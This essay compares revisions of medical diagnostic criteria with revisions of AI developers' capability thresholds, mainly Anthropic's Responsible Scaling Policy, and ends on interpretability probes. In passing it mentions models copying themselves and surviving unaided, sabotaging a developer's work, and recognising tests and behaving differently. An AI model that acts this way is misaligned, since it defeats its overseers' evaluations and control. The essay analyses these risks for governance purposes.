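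The wording of the criteria is the same in all these cases. A study that compares the 1996 and 2010 criteria therefore needs to report which formula it used, and ideally repeat the analysis with another. Otherwise, readers may attribute reclassifications to the criteria when a different formula would reverse them.

### Four separate questions

The 2015 review separates four qualities that are easy to run together when someone asks whether the new criteria are "better".

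Objectivity means that the result does not depend on which doctor applies the criteria. The 2010 revision probably made the criteria more objective, because it dropped some subjective wording, such as whether a chest deformity was severe enough to need surgery, and set conditions for calling a variant causal. Loeys and colleagues define mitral valve prolapse as a valve leaflet crossing the plane of the valve's ring while the heart contracts, but they leave dural ectasia to local standards. The review's criticism that the revision did not specify how to define either condition is therefore correct only for dural ectasia.

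Reliability means that the same patient gets the same diagnosis on repeated assessment. The review found no study that had measured this for the two sets of criteria. It suggests that their similar overall results may point to similar reliability, but this argument is weak because two doctors could each diagnose 35 of the same 100 patients and choose different people. The Danish registry study shows how much a diagnosis can depend on judgement. Medical records were not enough to settle the diagnosis for 111 people, so three specialists decided those cases by consensus. They confirmed 46, about one in nine of all the confirmed cases.

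Checking validity, meaning whether the diagnosis is correct, requires a reference standard. The review considered whether any single sign could serve as that standard. A good candidate would multiply the odds of disease by more than 10 when present and cut them to less than a tenth when absent, but no clinical sign of Marfan syndrome does both.

Usefulness is a matter of degree and depends on the setting. A diagnosis can guide treatment, relieve a family's uncertainty, or cost more than a health system can pay. Criteria that rely on sequencing may be more useful in a well-equipped clinic than elsewhere, even if they are equally valid in both. According to the review, doctors, researchers and patients have to negotiate these priorities. Most of what the comparisons established concerns usefulness, including the finding that the 2010 criteria are easier to use.

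### Judging the criteria by what happens to patients

Danish national statistics cannot provide an outside check on whether the looser Berlin criteria produced more diagnoses. The Danish study found no change in the number of new diagnoses when the criteria changed in 1986, 1996 and 2010, but it had reassessed everyone under the 2010 criteria, including people diagnosed decades earlier. Patients who had qualified only under the Berlin criteria would therefore have been left out of the count for every year.

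A better check would be to follow patients who meet one set of criteria but not the other, and count how many later have a torn aorta. This would directly test the 2010 panel's main aim, although it would measure risk to the aorta, not whether someone has the syndrome. Ágg and colleagues studied predictors of aortic tears in patients from a Hungarian registry of 221 people. But they had confirmed each patient's original diagnosis under the 2010 criteria, so the study cannot show what happens to people who meet only one set.

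Such a study would have to be large. The 2015 review cites English hospital data in which 159 of 4,468 patients (3.6 percent) had an aortic tear over an average of 6.9 years. If the people who lost the diagnosis ran the same risk, we would expect three or four tears in that time among the roughly 100 in Faivre's study, and fewer than one among the 16 in Radonic's. Researchers would need a registry that combined many clinics to distinguish a moderately lower risk from chance.

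Treatment complicates the comparison further. People who keep the diagnosis may get more scans, drugs and preventive surgery, all meant to stop the aorta from tearing. A low rate of tears among them could mean they were never in much danger or that their care worked. Counting preventive operations as well as tears would not solve this, because surgeons decide when to operate largely by the width of the aorta, which is already part of the criteria. The fairest comparison would come from clinics like the one Aalberts and colleagues describe, where patients had the same follow-up whichever diagnosis they received.

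## Deciding whether a new test should define the condition

The 2010 Ghent criteria treat a causal FBN1 variant as one finding among several. Panels for two other diseases gave more weight to a new test. In 2000, cardiologists redefined heart attack around a blood test, although they still required other evidence. In 2024, an Alzheimer's Association workgroup went further and allowed a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a scan or laboratory test alone, even in people with no symptoms. A rival group of specialists rejected that change within months.

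### A blood test for heart attacks

A heart attack, or myocardial infarction, is the death of heart muscle from a prolonged lack of oxygen. The World Health Organization's definition, which dates from the 1950s to 1970s, relied mainly on the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors later added blood tests for creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged muscle, including muscles other than the heart. Troponin, a protein that helps heart muscle contract, is a more specific marker because the forms that laboratories measure occur almost exclusively in the heart.

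*Myocardial infarction redefined* (2000), by a joint committee of European and American cardiologists, put troponin at the center of the diagnosis. A patient had an acute infarction if troponin rose and then gradually fell, and if at least one of these was also present:

- symptoms of ischemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle), such as chest pain
- new abnormal Q waves, an ECG pattern typical of dead muscle
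- other ECG changes that indicate ischemia
- a procedure on the coronary arteries, such as angioplasty

The committee did not strictly require troponin. It also accepted a quicker rise and fall in CK-MB, the form of creatine kinase most typical of the heart, or post-mortem evidence of an infarction alone. New Q waves were enough to diagnose a past infarction, since troponin might already have returned to normal.

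### How many more patients had heart attacks

Roger, Killian and colleagues (2006), in *Redefinition of myocardial infarction*, measured the effect in Olmsted County, Minnesota. Between November 2002 and March 2005, they studied patients who came to a local hospital or clinic with raised troponin, measured their creatine kinase at the same time, and applied both definitions to each patient. They counted 538 infarctions using changes in troponin and 327 using creatine kinase. Because the study included only patients with raised troponin, it would have missed anyone who lost the diagnosis by meeting the older definition with normal troponin.

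The additional patients were less severely ill on average. They were more likely to survive than patients who met the older criteria, and fewer had ST elevation, an ECG pattern doctors use to select patients for urgent treatment to reopen an artery. Their doctors also diagnosed infarction less often, recording it for 42 percent of patients who qualified only through troponin, compared with 74 percent of those who met the older criteria.

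A change of this size can distort statistics for years. *Can we monitor heart attack in the troponin era* compared hospital admissions in 1998 and 2003. The rate of definite infarctions rose by 17 percent with troponin included but fell by 18 percent without it. Such a change also affects survival figures. Suppose 100 patients meet the old definition of infarction and 20 of them die. If a new definition adds 60 patients with milder cases, 4 of whom die, the death rate falls from 20 to 15 percent, although no patient has fared any better.

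### Separating injury from infarction

As laboratories learned to detect smaller amounts of troponin, they found it in more people who had not had a heart attack. Thygesen, Alpert and colleagues' *Fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2018)* lists kidney disease, severe infection, heart failure and strenuous exercise among the other causes. It therefore uses a separate term, "myocardial injury", for troponin above the 99th percentile of a reference population, and calls the injury acute if the level is rising or falling. Infarction requires acute injury plus evidence of ischemia, which can come from symptoms, the ECG, a scan or a clot.

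Two patients with identical troponin results can therefore receive different diagnoses. A patient with chest pain and new ECG changes is diagnosed with an infarction, while one with a severe infection and no sign of ischemia is diagnosed with an acute injury, which the doctor can revise if such signs turn up later. People who die with typical symptoms and ECG changes before anyone can take blood also count as having had an infarction, even though they have no troponin result.

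The cause matters because it determines the treatment. A clot on a ruptured plaque may call for a procedure to reopen the artery. An infarction can also happen when a bleeding stomach leaves the blood short of oxygen, and then the priority is to treat the bleeding. A troponin test cannot distinguish between these patients. MDedge's *A ‘mess’ of a diagnosis* describes how hard cardiologists find it to distinguish infarctions of the second kind from injury without ischemia.

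A more sensitive test makes the other evidence needed for a diagnosis more important. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* examined what happened when hospitals adopted a more sensitive test with separate limits for women and men. Among the women with an agreed diagnosis, 1,270 had raised troponin only by the new standard. Specialists concluded that 401 of them (32 percent) had a classic heart attack, caused by a clot or ruptured plaque, but 673 (53 percent) had heart injury without ischemia. A definition based on raised troponin alone would have counted all 1,270 women as having had a heart attack.

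It is less clear that finding these cases helps the patients. *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome* cites an earlier study in which a lower threshold was associated with fewer later heart attacks and deaths among the people it reclassified. The paper's own trial, which randomized when hospitals switched to the sensitive test, found no such reduction after a year.

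The Fifth Universal Definition, released in August 2026, keeps the distinction between injury and infarction, so doctors still have to work out why troponin is raised. It now defines injury by sex-specific troponin limits and replaces the old numbered types of infarction with three named groups: primary infarctions, which start in the coronary arteries; secondary infarctions, in which another acute illness deprives the heart of oxygen; and infarctions that follow a procedure (summarized for the American Heart Association in Nedungadi, 2026, *Top Things to Know*).

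### Alzheimer's disease without symptoms

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques of a protein called amyloid beta and tangles of another called tau. For most of the twentieth century, doctors could confirm them only after death. Now a positron emission tomography (PET) scan can show amyloid in a living brain, and tests of spinal fluid or blood can detect related changes.

*Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) sets out the Alzheimer's Association's position, which defines the disease as a biological process that starts while people still feel well. One abnormal result on an approved "Core 1" test is enough for the diagnosis. These tests are amyloid scans, certain spinal-fluid ratios and sufficiently accurate blood tests. "Core 2" tests, such as a tau scan, usually become abnormal later, and doctors use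 them to judge how far the disease has advanced and how soon symptoms may follow.

The workgroup said it revised the criteria when it did because regulators had approved the first drugs that act on the underlying disease, good blood tests had become available, and research had shown that scans and fluid tests are not interchangeable for every purpose. An older argument for separating the disease from its symptoms is that other disorders can cause the same memory loss, so a diagnosis based on symptoms alone will sometimes be wrong.

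The International Working Group, a separate body that had itself proposed in 2007 using biomarkers in diagnosis, replied in November 2024 with *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues). Its objection concerns people whose memory and thinking are normal. For patients who already have symptoms, the two sets of criteria lead to much the same diagnosis. For people without symptoms, the group would mostly replace "Alzheimer's disease" with "at risk", and reserve "presymptomatic" disease for those whose test results or genes indicate that symptoms are likely.

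Critics of defining Alzheimer's disease by a positive test point out that pathologists often find plaques and tangles in old people who died with no mental decline. Older brains also commonly contain other abnormal proteins, and tests for those are being developed. The critics worry that if each positive test established a disease, a person with a normal memory could have three brain diseases at once.

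### What an abnormal result predicts

Dubois and colleagues cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with an abnormal amyloid test has a 21.9 percent lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia. That is 1.7 times the risk for a man of similar age with a normal test, whose risk is therefore about 13 percent. In other research groups, 17 percent of people with an abnormal amyloid result and no symptoms developed mild cognitive impairment, a stage short of dementia, within six years.

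Plaques could still be harmful despite these figures. Lifetime risk is low partly because many people die of something else first, and a man who dies of cancer at 75 might have developed dementia at 85. But someone deciding whether to tell their family or retire early needs to know the chance that they will actually develop dementia, and most people with this result won't.

Under the Association's definition, a person's risk of dementia affects their prognosis but not whether they have the disease. Jack and colleagues write that people with abnormal results and no symptoms "are not at risk for a disease they already have". They judge a diagnostic test by how well it detects plaques, and require at least 90 percent accuracy, measured against autopsy or an approved substitute, in the kind of people who will take the test.

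Accuracy here means the share of all results that are correct, and it can conceal a good deal. In a group where only one person in ten had plaques, a useless test that always came back normal would be 90 percent accurate. The workgroup also expects blood tests to match approved spinal-fluid tests, which excludes anything so crude. But as with scans of the aorta, the share of false alarms still depends on who takes the test. Suppose a test has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity:

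| 1,000 people tested | With plaques | Correct positives | False positives | Share of positives that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory clinic | 700 | 630 | 30 | 5% |
| People without symptoms | 200 | 180 | 80 | 31% |

(The numbers of people with plaques are invented.) So people without symptoms would not know whether they have plaques or whether any plaques will ever affect them.

### The comparison with cancer and heart disease

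The Association's workgroup defends its definition partly by comparing it with how other diseases are defined. According to the medical news site MDedge, Jack said that doctors have long defined cancer, heart disease and diabetes by their biology. An early breast tumor, for example, is cancer before the patient notices anything.

Dubois and colleagues answer that such tumors usually cause symptoms within a fairly predictable time. They accept the comparison for people with certain inherited mutations, almost all of whom develop symptoms within a normal lifespan, and for people with Down syndrome, who overproduce amyloid. For everyone else, they prefer to compare amyloid to high cholesterol, which doctors treat as a risk factor for a heart attack.

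The definition of a heart attack partly supports both sides. It includes silent infarctions, which doctors can recognize from an ECG or scan in someone who never felt ill, so a disease need not cause symptoms. But a raised troponin level is not enough for the diagnosis, even when the laboratory has measured it reliably. The Association's criteria are closer to a rule that would count every myocardial injury as a heart attack.

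### Four conditions for letting a test define a disease

| Result | What it establishes | What may still be absent | Enough for the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal FBN1 variant | A genetic cause of Marfan syndrome | A widened aorta or a displaced lens | No |
| Raised troponin | Damage to heart muscle | Ischemia | No |
| Abnormal Core 1 test | Probable plaques and tangles | Any loss of memory or thinking | Yes for the Alzheimer's Association, no for the International Working Group |

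No panel published a list of conditions that a test must meet before it can define a disease, but the three cases suggest four.

The test should detect something with a known place in the chain of causes, though not necessarily the original cause. Troponin is a product of damage to heart muscle, and it became central to diagnosing infarction because cardiologists understood where it came from. Its role was limited because many other illnesses cause the same damage. There is a strong case that amyloid causes the inherited forms of Alzheimer's disease. For the common form, a 2012 consensus of neuropathologists, which Dubois and colleagues cite, held that the brain changes are necessary for the disease but not sufficient.

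Laboratories also have to measure the same thing in the same way. The limit for troponin depends on the test, so Thygesen and colleagues want medical records to name the test and give its limit and the full series of results. Jack and colleagues exclude some available Core 1 tests because they are not accurate enough. Amyloid testing meets this condition better than FBN1 testing, because two laboratories can disagree about whether an FBN1 variant is harmful and no autopsy can settle the matter.

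The test should also predict the outcome that gives the diagnosis its meaning. An amyloid test, for example, predicts plaques well but dementia poorly. But prediction alone isn't enough. Raised troponin signals a worse outlook even in patients without ischemia, yet cardiologists declined to call their condition a heart attack because it has different causes and needs different care.

Finally, the result should change what somebody does. For a patient with mild memory loss, an abnormal amyloid test can lead to treatment with drugs that clear amyloid from the brain. The Association's own criteria do not recommend testing people without symptoms, so the diagnosis would mostly reach those who took the test for another reason, such as research or private curiosity. The label would worry them and do them little good. This is the weakest part of the Association's case and the part most likely to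 change. If trials show that clearing amyloid early prevents dementia, doctors will have a good reason to test healthy people. Even then, they could treat an abnormal result without calling it Alzheimer's disease, just as they treat high cholesterol without calling it heart disease.

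## How AI developers set and revise capability thresholds

Specialists from many institutions decided how to redefine Marfan syndrome, heart attacks and Alzheimer's disease, whereas an AI developer writes its own capability thresholds, tests its own models against them, and can change them later. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy setting such thresholds, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, so its record is a good example of revision in practice.

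### The parts of a threshold policy

A threshold policy has five parts, and a developer can change any one of them without changing the others. The table lists the parts for new chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| Part | What it settles | Version 3.4, for new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Which harm the developer wants to prevent | An attack with a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 |
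| Threshold | How much ability is too much | A model that can take the place of the rare experts such a weapon now requires |
| Evidence rule | How to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold | No fixed tests; staff weigh all the evidence in a risk report |
| Consequence | What the developer then does | Anthropic extends its existing safeguards to more uses and advises policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats |
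| Decision | Who has the last word | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy |

Anthropic lists what it plans to do when a model reaches a capability threshold and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do. For new weapons, the second list says developers should make a strong argument that even a well-funded group could not use the model, or a stolen copy of it, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

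Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has become much less specific about the evidence needed to show that a model is below a capability threshold. Version 1.0 relied on tests chosen in advance, with a sixfold safety margin between the models that passed them and the danger level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both with a requirement to argue that each model is far enough from the threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be overly cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In the current version, Anthropic gives no detailed list of tests and acknowledges that two developers may disagree about what a good assessment looks like.

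Both approaches have drawbacks. A fixed test may measure the wrong thing, though outsiders can check whether a model passed it. An argument can be based on any kind of evidence, including kinds nobody had thought of when the policy was written, but its conclusion depends heavily on who weighs that evidence.

### Nine versions in under three years

The policy's changelog describes most of the revisions. The classification in the last column follows the five parts above.

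| Version | Change | Part affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided now prompts more testing instead of stronger safeguards | Consequence |
| 2.0 | An overall argument replaces tests fixed in advance | Evidence rule |
| 2.0 | AI research gets its own threshold | Threshold (new) |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | A threshold for helping state weapons programs appears, and the one for AI research splits into two levels | Threshold (new) |
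| 2.2 (May 2025) | The security standard then in preparation no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Consequence |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the industry, and drops the lower level for AI research | Consequence and threshold |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic defines "doubled" progress | Threshold (mostly clarified) |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | A trust gains the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Decision |
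| 3.3 (May 2026) | Anthropic rewrites the threshold for new weapons | Threshold (moved) |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic narrows the threshold for AI research | Threshold (moved) |

Some of these changes would be easy to miss without the changelog. Version 2.2 kept the capability threshold the same but reduced the protection required for a model that reached it. It did this by altering a single footnote, which had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the security standard. Anthropic argued that the standard was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly affected that risk.

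### From helping weapon-makers to replacing experts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set a threshold for new weapons that a model crossed if it could "significantly help threat actors", for example a moderately funded team with expert support. The weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May, version 3.3 changed both parts of the definition. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do everything, from designing the weapon to deploying it, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. But the weapon's consequences need only be comparable to those of COVID-19.

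These two edits pull in opposite directions, as two invented models show.

| Model | February wording | May wording |
|---|---|---|
| Saves an expert team two years of work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs its specialist | Crosses | Does not cross |
| Replaces the specialist, for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Does not cross | Crosses |

The revision therefore changed the threshold without simply raising or lowering it. Models that can assist experts but not replace them are probably the more common kind, since AI systems are likely to reach that stage first. If so, the revision makes a given model more likely to stay below the threshold. Anthropic's stated aim of matching the threat better is plausible, because a team that already employs the necessary specialist could be dangerous without AI.

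A footnote in the new wording sets the baseline for comparison as a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each model with the one before it, find a small improvement every time, and never reach the threshold. The aortic Z-score needs a stable reference group for the same reason.

Anthropic's own planned response to crossing this threshold is the same in both versions, and the evidence is no easier to gather. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long trial it had supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

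"Replacing a specialist" is a clearer idea than "significant help", but it is harder to test. Researchers can measure whether people complete a laboratory task faster with a model than without it, but they cannot run an experiment to show whether a team with a model could carry out an entire weapons program.

### What counts as doubled progress

The threshold for AI research exists because AI that speeds up AI development could make every other danger arrive sooner. Version 1.0 had no such threshold. Version 2.0 added one, and version 2.1 split it into two levels. A model reaches the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

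In February 2026, Anthropic had trouble ruling out the lower level for Claude Opus 4.6 and relied on more subjective judgement than it wanted. Given this uncertainty, it did part of what the threshold would have required anyway, publishing a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It had promised such a report for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6.

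Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the lower level, so a model that could replace entry-level researchers no longer crossed any research threshold. The new version still covered sabotage under a separate heading, which applies to AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives wide access, whatever their skill at research. Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with milder consequences. Version 3.4 repeats this remark but does not add such thresholds.

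Only the higher level remained, and its test was two years of progress in one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect from April 2, adopted the first meaning.

The difference is large. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81, so progress has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold scaleup. The pace relative to normal is:

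Pace = log(effective scaleup) ÷ log(9)

| Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Effective scaleup | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

The 9-fold and 81-fold figures are Anthropic's example, and the middle row extends it. If AI let researchers do two years of work on algorithms in one, the overall pace would rise by only half, because computing power would still be growing at its old rate. To reach the threshold through algorithms alone, they would have to do three years of that work in one.

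Anthropic called the April edit minor on its website but referred in the changelog to "some substantive changes". If the old wording is read as referring to researchers' productivity, the edit made the threshold harder to reach.

Version 3.4 raised the threshold again for one type of case. If computing power stopped growing, AI progress would slow to half its normal pace. If AI then doubled progress in algorithms, the overall pace would return to normal, which is twice what it would have been without AI's contribution. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect that. A fair objection is that if computing power started growing again, the pace would jump at once to 1.5 times normal, and the threshold would have given no warning of the acceleration AI had already produced.

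Under the current wording, a developer can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is that its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. The second is that progress is running, or is about to run, at twice the pace expected without much help from AI and twice the fastest pace seen over at least three generations of models without such help. For the second, it need only be plausible that automation is responsible for much of the doubling, but the trend must point to further acceleration.

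This changed the rule for what counts as evidence as well as the threshold. In February the assessment depended on what a particular model could do, but by July it depended mainly on how fast the field or the company was progressing, which no test of a single model can measure.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic soon applied the new wording in its August 2026 risk report, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations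 leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. An aortic Z-score of 1.97 is similarly hard to distinguish from 2, but a doctor can repeat the scan next year. A developer that waits a year may find that AI progress has far outpaced its precautions.

METR also studied Anthropic's acceleration more broadly and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). This differs from the policy's comparison because AI may already have been contributing a year earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, still concluded on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra, 2026).

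Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and in a November 2 document for investors it said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In another on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had reported, with some uncertainty, that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

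Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so a developer that counts its expectations can act sooner than one that waits for benchmarks. But outsiders can examine past results more easily than forecasts. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

Anthropic has also not fully updated the rest of the policy to match its new wording. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic's promises to delay development under certain conditions use the same term. It is unclear whether any of these provisions apply if the company has met the threshold but none of its models has.

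### Who approves and reviews a change

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has a section on the revisions to both thresholds. No outsider has to agree to the changes, whereas the Marfan panel of 2007 consisted of specialists from several countries.

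OpenAI and Google DeepMind also keep the decision inside the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls for a review at least once a year. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers proposed changes and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board can overrule them. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI says so publicly and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind expects to change its Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) as understanding of the risks improves. Under that framework, company councils approve the response when a model reaches an early-warning level.

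OpenAI and Google DeepMind have drawn opposite conclusions about the same kind of risk. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, and that September Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

Recent rules require developers to explain such changes but not to get permission first. Under California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, a large developer must review its safety framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to keep a changelog that gives reasons for each change and to send the updated framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

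These rules may not apply to the thresholds described above. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and Anthropic addresses legal requirements in other documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic may therefore not have to justify a change to the voluntary policy unless it makes the same change in the legal document.

Outside reviewers can still test the reasoning. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, so METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review. This is the most useful kind of check because METR challenged the argument itself and left a public record.

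According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid giving away information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable in this field, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's word for a conclusion that METR itself considers quite uncertain.

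### Do developers loosen the rules as models approach them?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic withdrew that commitment in Version 3.0 (2026). In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that nothing in the new version is a commitment. He argued that if Anthropic's recommendations to the industry describe what safety requires, then by the company's own account anything less is not enough.

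Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, answered such criticism in a personal capacity on the day of the release. His post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic's own staff had given this impression by saying in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that critics should hold the company to it.

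Anthropic officially gives three reasons for the change: it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the remaining safeguards so that they were easy to achieve, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

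That last argument is a good one, because quietly weakening the definitions in a strictly worded policy is worse than openly dropping a commitment. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI similarly prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep. But they fear that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequately replacing them.

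The timing of several revisions gives the critics their best evidence:

- In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version extended the deadline to six months, and also dropped the sixfold safety margin, which some of the tests had not been designed to establish.
- In May 2025 it took sophisticated insiders out of its new security standard in the same month that it first put the standard into effect.
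- In February 2026 it removed the lower AI research threshold two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule it out.
- In July 2026 it narrowed the remaining threshold one week before the date on which, METR believes, its models may already have crossed it.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, saying, for instance, that the short deadline had led to rushed tests and that the extra three days had produced better ones. The timing of a change doesn't show whether it was made in good faith, because a rule is first seriously tested when a model comes close to the threshold, and honest developers would also discover its faults then. The doctors who revised the Berlin criteria likewise learned what was wrong with them from patients near the diagnostic boundary.

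Some of Anthropic's revisions made its rules stricter, as would be expected if it were only correcting errors. It added thresholds in 2025, gave the trust more power over reviews, and lowered the amount of harm a new weapon must be able to cause. But most of the revisions that affected whether Anthropic would have to stop or delay its own work made that less likely. This does not show bad faith, since competition could push a sincere company the same way, but it is a reason to ask for stronger evidence if the next change has the same effect.

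Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving its safeguards, and the company says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot reach it. It also archives old goals in their original words. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows, for example, a goal from February 2026 to find weaknesses in its own safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic reports completing this goal in October, three months ahead of schedule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no equivalent promise about capability thresholds.

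The announcement of November 10 complicates the critics' account, because Anthropic declared a threshold met when it could have waited for firmer data. The weaker consequences may have made this easier. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold by keeping comprehensive logs of AI development, pursuing ambitious security research, and checking its models' behavior, partly through interpretability. None of these measures requires it to stop training. A company has less reason to dispute that it has crossed a threshold when the consequences are mild, so milder consequences may make classification more honest while reducing protection.

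Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he proposes laws that would include speed limits on self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

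Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If self-improvement took six generations of models to reach a dangerous level, which Häggström considers optimistic, the waiting periods would total 12 weeks. Anthropic told investors in its November 2 filing that it was considering a further change to the policy to keep the development of its most advanced models under human control, according to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

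## What interpretability tools can show about a model's capabilities

A low score on a behavioural evaluation has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability and not use it, or it may have recognized the test and behaved differently as a result. An interpretability tool could help a developer choose between these explanations, but the developer has to be clear about which question the tool answers:

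- Can the model do the task?
- Would it do the task if it had the chance?
- Was the test valid, or did something such as test recognition distort the result?

Capability thresholds mainly concern what a model can do, but the interpretability results of 2025 and 2026 mainly address whether tests were valid and, to a lesser extent, what models would do. None of the studies below directly measures whether a model could design a weapon or take over a research program. Researchers may find that a model's internal activity carries information about a dangerous subject, but a long project also requires planning and recovering from mistakes, and evaluators usually test those abilities by having the model attempt the work.

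### Linear probes

As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe takes in one activation and gives out one score:

Score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the activation, and researchers set the weights w and the constant b by fitting the probe to labelled examples. For example, an activation of (0.5, 2, −1), weights of (1, 0.5, −1) and b = −1 give a score of 0.5 + 1 + 1 − 1, or 1.5. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

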